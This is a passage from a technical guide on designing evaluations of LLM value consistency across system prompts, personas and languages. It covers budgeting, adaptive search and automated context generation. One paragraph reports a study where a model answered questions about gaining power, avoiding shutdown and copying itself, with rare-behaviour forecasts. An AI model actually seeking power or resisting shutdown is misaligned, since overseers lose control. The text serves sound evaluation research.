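The yes/no score from the previous section, for example, has components of 0.02 for context, 0.03 for item, 0.04 for the interaction and 0.10 for noise. The table compares three ways to divide 6,000 calls. Its last column gives the approximate relative error in the estimated spread across contexts, assuming context effects follow a bell curve.

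| Contexts × items × repeats | Context term | Item term | Interaction term | Noise term | Standard error of average | Relative error of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 30 × 10 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00007 | 0.00002 | 0.046 | 18% |
| 200 × 30 × 1 | 0.00010 | 0.00100 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.034 | 6% |
| 60 × 100 × 1 | 0.00033 | 0.00030 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.026 | 10% |

The noise term depends only on the total number of calls, so it is the same in every row. With a fixed budget, repeats therefore can't make the average more precise, and they leave fewer calls for new contexts or items. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds the same for models used as graders, although its measure also has a quadratic noise term, which repeats do reduce.

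With one answer per pair, the average is most precise when C/I equals σ²(context)/σ²(item). Here that ratio is 2/3, which gives about 63 contexts and 95 items, so the third plan is close to the best. The second plan is better for measuring the spread, because the precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of contexts.

The company can estimate the average even more precisely if it gives up the full grid. If a script can generate contexts freely, each of the 6,000 calls can use a new context, with each of 100 items asked 60 times. The standard error falls to 0.018. But each context now has only one answer, so the company learns almost nothing about any particular context.

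### What the formula assumes

The formula treats contexts and items as random draws from large pools. If the company treats its 30 statements as fixed, the item term disappears, and the standard error of the 200-context plan falls from 0.034 to 0.011. If the pool of contexts is small, the context term shrinks by the share of the pool tested. For example, testing 8 of a company's 10 system prompts multiplies the term by 1 − 8/10 = 0.2.

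The draws also have to be independent, and they aren't when many prompts derive from the same few texts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on a mathematics benchmark that contains many variants of each question template. The standard deviation of a model's average score over 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates.

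The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of variants per source and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same source. Qiu's pilot data gave a ρ of 0.74, so ten variants per template give 1 + 9 × 0.74 ≈ 7.7. The variance is 7.7 times as large as with independent problems, and 100 problems are worth about 13. Value questions may have a different ρ, but a sweep with 100 system prompts rewritten from ten originals has the same weakness.

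Repeated answers must also be independent. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 grades from language models and at first found no noise, because the service relaying the requests had cached earlier responses and 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies. Researchers should turn off caching, or at least check the response identifiers, before concluding that a model is perfectly consistent.

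### When repeats are worth paying for

A researcher who wants to judge a single cell, meaning one item in one context, needs repeated answers. If the noise variance is 0.10, one answer has a standard deviation of 0.32, and reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 0.10/0.05² = 40 answers. A customer complaint about one particular prompt also calls for repeats, because an average over other contexts doesn't help.

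Repeats are also needed to separate the noise from the interaction. This separation matters when the company wants to know whether contexts shift particular items. It isn't needed for the standard error of the average or the estimate of the overall spread, which require only the sum of the two.

A small number of repeats is enough to estimate the noise variance. The company could pick 200 of its context-item pairs at random and ask each a second time, which takes 200 extra calls. For yes/no answers, the estimated noise variance is half the share of pairs whose two answers differ. If the answers differ for 40 of the 200 pairs, the estimate is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.014.

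Repeated runs that agree can justify a narrower confidence interval. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a fixed budget between running new tasks and rerunning some of them, then uses the disagreement between runs to bound the error. If a pilot shows that some questions are much noisier than others, *Position* (2025) recommends setting each question's number of repeats in proportion to its standard deviation.

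### Planning from a pilot

The researcher doesn't know the variance components before the first sweep. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological measurement, addresses this with two studies. The first, a generalizability study, is a small pilot that crosses the factors to estimate the components. The second, a decision study, puts those estimates into a formula like the one above to predict the error of each design the researcher might run next.

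*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies this to several tasks. In one, a safety test, three graders judged 141 responses from four models. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, the interaction between grader and item for another 16.7%, and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%. The decision study predicted that three graders and three prompts, without repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls as a single grader and prompt. Using five prompts and eight repeats with three graders would raise this to 120 times as many calls and reduce the error by only another 5%.

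The paper also checked such a plan against known answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan used calls on new questions first and added prompts only when the questions ran out. Asking every question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the plan for the same number of calls. Asking each question once under one prompt worked well until the questions ran out, and then its error stopped falling. With larger numbers of calls, the plan had about half that error.

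More data can make a conclusion worse if it all comes from one setting. In a third test, models graded pairs of chatbot answers, and the target was the average over three graders and five prompts. The usual 95% interval, based on one grader and one prompt, contained the target reasonably often with 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because it had narrowed around the value for that one setting rather than the average.

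A single flawed prompt can distort a pilot's estimate of how much variance is due to prompts. The MMLU experiment originally had a fifth prompt that didn't ask for a letter, so many answers were cut off before the model gave one. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. A value sweep can have the same problem if the grader can't read the answers from one context.

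*Knowledge without Wisdom* shows how much the division of calls depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on aspects of teaching, using three types of prompt: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with extra details of the rating scale. The study analysed the squared error between each rating and how much the teacher's pupils had learned. Choice of model accounted for 7% of the variation in this error and choice of prompt for 2%. Interactions involving the transcript accounted for larger shares, such as 19% for the interaction between model, rating item and transcript.

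The decision study then estimated how reliably the design measured the error that all the models shared on a given item and transcript. Reliability is the variance of the quantity of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, so it runs from 0 to 1. Averaging over all 16 models and three prompts gave a reliability of 0.66, about the same as earlier research found for human raters. However, the 95% interval for the prompt's share ran from 0 to 58%, because three prompts are too few to estimate it well. A plan based on the 2% estimate could therefore badly underestimate the number of prompts needed.

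### Why more items can't rescue a single context

If the aim is to compare models, the quantity of interest is the variance between models. Anand showed that with one grader, reliability can't rise above

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × grader))

however many items the test has. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, this ceiling was 0.80 for a panel of six current graders and 0.60 when the panel also included three others, one of them deliberately weak.

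The same algebra applies when researchers compare models under one system prompt, with the interaction between model and context replacing the interaction with the grader. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, the model accounted for 2.5% of the variance on the economic axis and the interaction for 8.4%. A comparison in one randomly chosen context from that study would therefore have a reliability of at most 2.5/(2.5 + 8.4), or about 0.23. The ceiling would probably be higher for ordinary system prompts, since those contexts were mostly strong political personas. Adding statements would not raise the ceiling.

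### How accurate are the plans?

Qiu compared forecasts from a pilot with results on questions the pilot had not used. The median forecast over 20 random splits of the questions was that concentrating 100 problems on ten templates would make the standard deviation 3.49 times as large, and the measured median was 3.52. Individual forecasts were off by up to 16% when the pilot had 15 source questions, and often by much more when it had six. The forecasts included a correction for the small pool of templates, without which the predicted ratio was only 2.77.

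The pilot took 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it is worth running only if the researcher reuses the components. Earlier results can serve as a pilot that needs no new calls. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu found that the published results of three earlier systems were enough to plan a typical new system's evaluation. But individual systems differed considerably, so a company that plans a sweep of a new model from its predecessor's results should re-estimate the components afterwards.

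Dividing the calls between contexts and items doesn't require precise estimates of the components. If the true context component in the example were 0.03 instead of 0.02, the 60 × 100 plan would have a standard error of 0.0287, compared with 0.0282 for the best possible plan. The mistake would have a larger effect on the company's estimate of the standard error, which would have been 0.026 instead of 0.0287.

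### Predicting scores in untested cells

A sweep that spreads its calls thinly over many contexts leaves most pairs of context and item untested. A statistical model can fill these gaps. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval, which gives each prompt a strength θ and each question a difficulty β and assumes that

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

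The researcher tests a small share of the pairs, each time choosing a prompt and then a question with the fewest tests so far. Fitting the formula to the answers gives every θ and β, which predict the results for the untested pairs. Some versions also use a prompt's text to estimate its θ. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts with about as many model calls as testing two prompts in full. The median took the fewest tests to estimate, while the best and worst prompts remained hard to estimate.

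For a value sweep, "correct" can be replaced with "puts the sale first". But the formula has no interaction between context and item, so each context must move all items in the same direction. If Spanish makes a model less honest about refunds and more honest about prices, the predicted scores will hide both changes. PromptEval is therefore better for estimating the overall spread than for finding particular items that shift.

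A newer method, from *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026), estimates the distribution of success rates across prompts without predicting individual cells. It separates real differences between prompts from chance by assuming that the rates follow a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which are flexible curves on the range from 0 to 1. With 300 answers over 100 prompts, each prompt has about three, so its raw score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Even if every prompt had a true rate of 70%, chance alone would give the raw scores a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

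With 300 answers on MMLU, Tironi and colleagues' method estimated the distribution with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the version of PromptEval that does not use the text of the prompts. Across three benchmarks and five budgets, it reduced the error by 46% on average. The version of PromptEval that uses the text was still better on one benchmark and at larger MMLU budgets. Tironi and colleagues' method also does not account for differences in question difficulty, which is a weakness for value items that differ widely in how much agreement they attract.

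Other methods use results from other models. *N²* (2025) fills gaps in the PromptEval data by finding models and tasks with similar results. These predictions can be biased, especially for a new model with unusual values. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses predicted scores while keeping each model's estimated average unbiased. The simplest way to do this is to test some cells at random and subtract the predictions' average error on those cells from the predicted average.

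### Shifts too rare to appear in the sample

All these methods estimate averages and typical spreads, but a company may worry more about a rare context that makes the model dishonest. With 20 statements and no repeats, 6,000 calls cover 300 contexts. If a share *p* of all contexts shifted the model, the chance of seeing no shift in those 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so if none of the 300 shows a shift, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of contexts cause one.

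The sweep by Debevc and colleagues had 134,400 possible cells for each persona, so 1% is still about 1,340 cells. The upper limit is about 3/n after *n* contexts without a shift, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 contexts. The calculation also assumes that the company recognises every shift. If it notices only 60% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a sample without failures. They measure each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even when it is low, and study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the value that this probability exceeds for only one prompt in *n*. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large *n*, ln(−ln Q(n)) falls linearly with ln *n*. They fit this line to the ten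 highest probabilities in the sample and extend it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose one system prompt in 100 gives a dishonest answer at least 1% of the time, and one in 1,000 does so at least 5% of the time. Then −ln Q falls from 4.6 to 3.0, a factor of 0.65. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold steps gives 1.95 and 1.27, so the forecast probability of a dishonest answer is 14% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 28% for the worst in 100,000.

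One experiment by Jones and colleagues closely resembles a context sweep. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. The same model answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the unwanted answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

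The forecasts were less accurate when no prompt in the sample had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a company would need them most. In that case, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Forecasts of how many prompts would cross 0.5 were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method, so they give only a rough idea of how common the shift is.

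The method needs a probability for each context rather than a single answer. Jones and colleagues could usually read these probabilities directly from the model. In a test with harmful instructions they couldn't, so they collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Forecasting rare shifts can therefore still require many repeats. The forecast also assumes that future contexts come from the same pool as the sample. If a shift occurs only with an unusual combination that no sampled context comes close to, the ten highest probabilities won't reflect it.

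## When should earlier answers decide which context to test next?

In every design so far, the researcher fixes the full list of calls before the model gives its first answer. In an adaptive design, the researcher uses the answers as they arrive to choose the most useful remaining calls. Whether this reduces the number of calls needed depends on what the study is meant to measure.

### Averages and extremes

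A random sample fixed in advance is hard to improve on for estimating an average over contexts. It needs no earlier results, and its errors cancel out over many draws. Two studies of shortened benchmarks, *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) and *HoloCosm* (2026), find that randomly chosen questions often reproduce a full benchmark's results well, although any single selection can be unlucky. *HoloCosm* repeated the random selection ten times on each of three benchmarks, and the quality of the selections varied substantially. A sweep can reduce this variation by balancing its sample, for example with a Latin hypercube.

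Adaptive selection can distort an average. Suppose the company has 64 contexts, combining four personas, four languages and four system prompts. The model puts the sale ahead of honesty 60% of the time in one context and 20% of the time in the other 63, so the true average is 20.6%. If an adaptive search makes a sixth of its calls in the unusual context, the raw average will be about 27%.

Finding the extremes is a different task, because testing of a context can stop once it clearly isn't one of them. For consistency, the extremes are the contexts with the highest and lowest average scores m(c), and the difference between those scores is the largest shift. Both scores have to come from the same statements, or a context could look extreme only because it received harder ones.

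Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) searched for this kind of interval in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, but with task accuracy as the score. Their program, FormatSpread, varies separators, spacing and capitalization without changing the meaning. It uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and the second search reuses answers from the first. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 percentage points across 53 tasks, and the largest was 56. The search cost less than $10 per task on average.

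A company may instead want to count the contexts that cross a threshold. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, choose each new call to reduce the uncertainty in this count. If the threshold is 0.5, a context with ten hits in ten answers is almost certainly above it, while one with three hits in six could be on either side, so the next call goes to the second context. This method needed 43–44% fewer calls than giving every prompt the same number on two tests of AI agents, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench.

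The adaptive method saved nothing when used to count how many of 100 harmful requests GPT-4o-mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all of them almost always, and for most prompts it took many answers to confirm that the refusal rate was above 95%. With a threshold of 80% or lower, the method saved 54–84%. Adapting therefore loses much of its benefit when the threshold is close to the usual score.

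### Screening and sequential halving

The simplest adaptive plan has two stages. The company first makes a few calls for each context in an initial sample, then uses the remaining calls on the contexts with the most extreme results. It can also add variants of those contexts, each with one factor changed, since a variant may give more extreme results than anything in the initial sample.

Sequential halving repeats the elimination until one context remains. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes the version that Karnin and colleagues published in 2013. It splits the budget equally among the rounds and drops the worse half of the contexts after each one. With 64 contexts and 384 calls, there are six rounds of 64 calls:

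| Round | Contexts | Calls for each | Contexts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 1 |

The last remaining context has received 63 calls, compared with six under equal allocation. To find the lowest score as well, the company runs a second search that keeps the lower-scoring half each round. Both searches can share the first round, so together they take 64 + 2 × 320 = 704 calls.

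In the example with one context at 0.6 and 63 at 0.2, sequential halving finds the unusual context about 60% of the time if each round uses only the answers collected in that round, compared with 42% for equal allocation. Most of the failures happen in the first round, which permanently eliminates the unusual context in a quarter of all searches. The context has a 40% chance of producing no hit on its only call in that round, and it then ties with about 50 others for the remaining places.

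A two-stage plan avoids some of this risk. If the company gives each context three calls and then the best eight another 24 each, it also uses 384 calls and finds the unusual context about 63% of the time. More rounds are therefore not always better, especially when a single answer provides little information.

A single call per context also tests only one statement, and the answer to it may not change with context at all. It is safer to test all 20 statements each time. Every "call" in the table then becomes 20 calls, for a total of 7,680 in the search, but even the first round compares averages over 20 answers.

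The mathematical guarantees for sequential halving give little help at this scale. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) proves that the probability of returning a context more than ε below the best is at most

3 log₂ n × exp(−(ε²/32) × T/(n log₂ n))

for *n* contexts and *T* calls. With ε = 0.4, n = 64 and T = 384, this limit is about 18, which says nothing about a probability. Bringing it down to 5% would take around 450,000 calls. The formula describes how errors shrink as the budget grows, but a company that wants to know whether its own budget is large enough should simulate the search with plausible scores.

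### Choosing after every answer

Sequential halving makes decisions only at the end of a round. Other methods update after every answer or small batch. Statisticians call choosing what to test next a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler with many machines has to decide which to play next while still learning how well each one pays.

FormatSpread uses a bandit method called Thompson sampling. For yes/no answers, it works as follows:

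1. Describe the uncertainty about each context's rate with a Beta distribution. A context with S hits in N answers has the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), if all rates were equally plausible at the start.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Test the context with the highest draw, or the lowest when searching for the minimum.
4. Update that context's distribution and repeat.

Suppose one context has three hits in four answers and another has none in four. The second will produce the higher draw about 2% of the time, so the search mostly tests the first but occasionally returns to the second in case its early answers were unrepresentative.

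Concentrating samples on some contexts leaves the others poorly measured. *A Comparison of Methods for Adaptive Experimentation* (2022) recommends mixing Thompson sampling with random assignment when a study needs both extra data on the best option and precise estimates for all of them. This mix suits a company that wants to find the worst context and also report results for every language.

A context that leads early may have been lucky. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) corrects for this by ranking candidates on their estimated average minus one standard deviation. Its general starting assumption is an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it gives each answer a variance of 0.25. Under these assumptions, a context with three hits in three answers has an estimate of 0.66 ± 0.16, and one with 26 hits in 40 has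 0.63 ± 0.07. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves 0.50 and 0.56, so the better-tested context ranks first. A search for the lowest score would add the standard deviation instead.

Xie and colleagues decide what to test next using a Gittins index, which is higher for candidates that look promising, are still uncertain, or are cheap to test. They tried the method on stored results for combinations of models and prompts, including 1,500 for each subject in the MMLU knowledge test. It often found a combination close to the best for 1–2% of the cost of testing everything. The index also provides a stopping rule, which usually ended the search at 1–10% of the full cost.

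One context can cost much more to test than another, since a long conversation history uses many more tokens than a one-line system prompt. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such differences when several measures of quality matter at once.

A search may also need to reject unrealistic contexts. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, looked for the prompt that gave the best summaries among those that kept the summaries short. After each round, their method ranks prompts that seem to meet the length limit above those that don't, then drops the lowest-ranked. In the two settings with the clearest gains, it reached more than 80% of the best possible score in one and more than 90% in the other, while testing every prompt equally often reached 20–50%. A value sweep could replace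 the length limit with a minimum realism rating.

These 2026 prompt studies all optimise task performance rather than measure values. They show that adaptive search can work with noisy model answers, but the savings may differ for values. A search for good prompts can also stop at one that is nearly the best, whereas a consistency test needs both ends of the range. A company also cannot assume that the extremes it found for one model will apply to the next. Sclar and colleagues found only weak correlations between models in how well each format worked. Earlier extremes are useful starting points, as Wan and Wang's results with image questions suggest, but every model needs its own search.

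### Bayesian optimisation

The methods above mostly treat contexts as unrelated, so they do not use a result for the sales agent in Spanish to predict the result for the same agent in Portuguese. Bayesian optimisation uses similarities between contexts to make such predictions. It does this with a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the score of each untested context and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

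The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar contexts have similar scores. For categorical factors, one simple measure of similarity is

k(c, c′) = exp(−Σ wⱼ)

where the sum covers the factors on which the two contexts differ, and wⱼ is the weight of factor *j*. If persona has a weight of 1, language 0.5 and layout 0.1, two contexts that differ only in layout have a similarity of 0.90, and two that differ in persona and language have 0.22. The researcher estimates the weights from the answers, so a factor that makes little difference ends up with a small one.

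The search then has four steps:

1. Test a small balanced sample of contexts.
2. Fit the surrogate, which gives each untested context a predicted score μ and a standard deviation s.
3. Test the context with the highest μ + 2s, or the lowest μ − 2s when searching for the minimum.
4. Refit the surrogate with the new result and repeat.

If one context has a prediction of 0.50 ± 0.05 and another 0.40 ± 0.15, their values of μ + 2s are 0.60 and 0.70. The search tests the second context, although its prediction is lower, because that prediction is less certain and the true value could be more extreme.

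Like one-at-a-time testing, choosing contexts based on earlier answers can miss an isolated combination. If the model behaves badly only as a sales agent in Spanish, its answers in neighbouring contexts give the surrogate model no evidence of a problem. Starting with a covering array of strength 2 avoids this for pairs of levels.

Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, applied Bayesian optimisation to system prompts that have no predefined factors. A language model reads the prompts tested so far with their scores and proposes a few features that might matter, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format. It rates every prompt on these features, and a Gaussian process predicts scores from the ratings. The search picks promising feature values, and the model writes new prompts to match them. (The next section deals with contexts written by models.)

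Each search tested 30 prompts, in six batches of five. Across ten benchmark tasks, the method equalled or beat the rival method in 81% of comparisons. When Lin and colleagues sampled feature values at random instead of using the method's choices, results clearly worsened on some tasks. The gains were uneven. On logical expressions, the method reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a method that wrote prompts without using earlier scores, but on school mathematics the two reached 83.3% and 83.0%.

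A search of thirty evaluations also took at least several thousand calls to the target model, because each evaluation ran a prompt on a fixed set of questions, usually 250. Using that many questions made the scores fairly precise, which makes the surrogate easier to fit. A company with 64 contexts and a few hundred calls will probably do better with screening or sequential halving. Bayesian optimisation makes more sense when there are thousands of possible contexts and each one takes many calls to test properly.

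### Adaptive testing of items

Computerised adaptive testing comes from school and psychological exams, and it chooses questions rather than contexts. A candidate gets a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The test chooses each question using item response theory, which estimates the candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. The PromptEval formula in the previous section is the simplest item response model.

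Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, brought this method to values with a system called GETA. They assume that a model gives an acceptable answer to an item with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

where *a* is the model's value conformity, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *c* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from those just above. The Fisher information measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about *a*:

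F = c² × p(1 − p)

An item's information is greatest when *p* = 0.5, so the best item has a difficulty equal to the current estimate of the model's *a*. For a model with *a* = 1, an item with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2 has an information of 4 × 0.25 = 1. An item with the same *c* but *b* = 3 has an information of only 0.07, because the model almost always fails it, so it would take about 14 such items to match the first. The standard error of *a* is one divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 items like the first reduce it to 0.2.

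A fixed pool may run out of items that are hard enough. GETA avoids this by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to write items of a requested difficulty. In each round, the generator writes items to match the current estimate of a model's *a*, all the models under test answer them, and the system estimates the items' actual difficulty. It then uses the items close to the requested difficulty to update the estimate of *a* and those far from it to train the generator.

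Jiang and colleagues started from 15,000 existing items on social bias, ethics and toxicity, and tested eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Llama-2-70B. They then correlated GETA's scores with other measurements of the same models, and rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1:

| Version | Public safety leaderboards | New items of the same kind | Items from different sources | Overall |
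|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.793 | 0.875 |
| Without the generator | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| Ordinary adaptive testing | 0.643 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.759 |

These rescaled numbers look higher than ordinary correlations. If the rescaling is the usual (r + 1)/2, 0.890 corresponds to a correlation of 0.78. Eight models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Most of the improvement over ordinary adaptive testing came from a better way of estimating item difficulty, since removing the generator did little harm and even improved agreement on items from different sources.

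Jiang and colleagues say the test takes about 150 adaptive items, but the procedure needs far more answers. With their settings, the generator writes 100 items for each of eight models in each of ten rounds, for a total of 8,000 items. Every model answers all of them, which makes 64,000 pairs of model and item.

Ability tests show that an adaptive test can be short once its items have been calibrated. ATLAS, first released in November 2025 and described in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), needs up to 90% fewer items than a full benchmark. It includes a parameter for lucky guesses, picks each item at random from the five most informative, and stops when the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a 5,600-item test of everyday reasoning, 41 items chosen by ATLAS gave a more accurate estimate of a model's ability than 100 random ones.

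A hundred randomly selected questions estimated plain accuracy about as well as ATLAS did with fewer questions. The random questions had an average error of 4.9 percentage points on the WinoGrande test and 2.1 on TruthfulQA, while ATLAS had errors of 4.8 points with 70 questions and 2.3 points with 48. ATLAS also took its item difficulties from the answers of more than 3,000 models, and its ability estimates became less accurate for models released after the calibration. Most value questionnaires have no comparable collection of answers.

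Neither system measures consistency across contexts, because each gives a model one overall score. If a sweep uses adaptive testing to select different items for each context, the company also can't compare raw averages, since the items differ in difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, make the same point about security tests in which the tester adjusts the difficulty to each model. Comparing the estimates of *a* solves this only if each item is equally difficult in every context. As with PromptEval, an interaction between context and item breaks that assumption, and the result then depends on which items the algorithm chose. It is safer to select informative items in a pilot and use the same ones in every context.

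### Why the winner looks too extreme

A search that picks the highest score also picks good luck. Suppose all 64 contexts have a true rate of 0.2, so context has no effect, and each receives six calls. The probability that a particular context shows four or more hits is 1.7%. The probability that at least one of the 64 does is

1 − (1 − 0.017)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.67

In two out of three searches, the company will therefore find a context that seems to make the model dishonest at least 67% of the time. On average, the highest observed rate is 63% and the lowest is almost 0%, so the largest shift appears to be about 63 percentage points even though the true shift is zero.

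Sequential halving reduces this bias because it gives the finalists more calls. If every context has a true rate of 0.2, the winner's score over its 32 calls in the last round averages about 0.24. Including its answers from earlier rounds increases the bias, because the context advanced through those rounds partly by luck.

The remedy is to test the chosen context again with fresh calls and report only those results. With 40 new calls, a context with a true rate of 0.2 has a 0.3% chance of giving 16 or more hits, while one with a true rate of 0.6 has a more than 99% chance. The company should fix the number of calls and the threshold before it sees the new answers. If it checks five candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 1.5%. The lowest-scoring context needs the same check, because the largest shift depends on both that context and the chosen one. Some of the new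 calls can use statements not used in the search, to test whether the shift extends beyond the original items.

A confirmed context shows that a shift can happen, but not how often it does. To estimate the frequency, the company needs a separate random sample of contexts, drawn in proportion to real use and set aside before the search begins. If two of 100 random contexts cross the threshold, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.2% to 7%. This calculation should not include contexts that the search found.

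The report should also state the search budget, including the number of candidate contexts, the number of calls and the stopping rule. Even with perfect measurements, a longer search finds larger shifts. If the true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 0.31 among 10 contexts, 0.50 among 100 and 0.65 among 1,000. Sclar and colleagues describe the gaps they found with only ten random formats as lower bounds for this reason. Two models' largest shifts are comparable only if the same pool was searched equally thoroughly for both.

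## How can contexts that shift a model's values be generated automatically?

The searches in the previous section mostly choose from contexts that somebody has already listed. If the company's grid varies persona, language and system prompt, the company can find that the model becomes less honest as a sales agent in Spanish. But more calls or a better search of the grid won't reveal that the model becomes less honest when the system prompt mentions that the agent is one sale short of a monthly target, because nobody made the sales target a factor.

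A language model can propose contexts that the designer didn't think of. The usual method is a loop:

1. A generator, normally another language model, writes a batch of contexts.
2. The target model answers the value questions in each context.
3. A grader turns the answers into value scores.
4. The generator reads the contexts with their scores and writes the next batch.

In the honesty example, the generator could search for contexts that increase |m(c) − m(c₀)|, the distance between the average scores in the new context and a baseline. Suppose that mentioning the monthly target lowers the average from 5.2 to 4.6. The generator might next add to the context a bonus for reaching the target, or a manager who reads the conversations. Some studies leave out step 4, generate a very large batch once, and keep the texts with the highest scores.

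### Contexts that dictate the answer

A generator designed only to produce large shifts can succeed by telling the model what to answer. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* shows that such a result reveals little. The study uses 12 pairs of opposed Schwartz values, such as power and universalism, with three scenarios for each pair. It presents each of the 36 scenarios under eight prompt conditions, with five versions of each question, for a total of 1,440 questions. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered all of these and a 40-item questionnaire, producing 14,800 records.

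In an additional test, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were instructed to act as someone whose supreme principle was a single value, which the prompt named and defined. The named value ranked first in all 20 cases (ten values for each model). Without the instruction, power had ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max. The result shows that both models follow instructions, but it could come from a model with firm values or from one with none.

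Stakeholder roles had a similar effect. For example, a model might argue about mass surveillance as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 model-value combinations, the value scored highest in the role that favoured it, lower with no role, and lowest in the opposing role. Scores in the two roles differed by an average of 2.46 points on a six-point scale.

A third condition put the models under pressure without telling them which value to prefer. The prompt demanded an immediate choice between the two sides and ruled out compromise. Compared with the same conflicts without pressure, security gained priority and hedonism lost priority in all ten models. Three strengths of pressure produced similar shifts on Qwen3-Max, with an average correlation of 0.84. A generator should look for contexts like this, because the direction of the shift comes from the model and not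 from an instruction.

The line between influencing an answer and dictating it isn't sharp. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictScope, a pipeline that takes a list of values from the researcher, generates scenarios in which two of them conflict, and has a language model write the user's message. It then ranks the values based on the target model's free-text answers. Putting a detailed ranking into the system prompt improved the match with that ranking by only 14%, so even an explicit instruction may have only a moderate effect when it covers a full ranking of values.

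The company can use a second model to find and reject any context that mentions honesty or tells the model which side to take. It should still keep one context that directly orders the model to put sales first, as a control. If that order doesn't lower the honesty score, the statements or the grader are probably too insensitive to detect subtler effects.

The value question also has to stay the same. Liu and colleagues found that models moved away from protective values, such as harmlessness, and towards personal ones, such as user autonomy, when tests were open-ended rather than multiple-choice. A generator that can rewrite the question or the answer format can therefore produce a shift without changing the situation. The value-conflict study has a mild form of this problem, because GPT-4o wrote separate questions for each condition, so the details of a scenario could change along with the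 pressure. In a sweep, it is safer to let the generator write only the surrounding text and have a script insert the company's 20 statements word for word.

### AdAEM: questions that separate models

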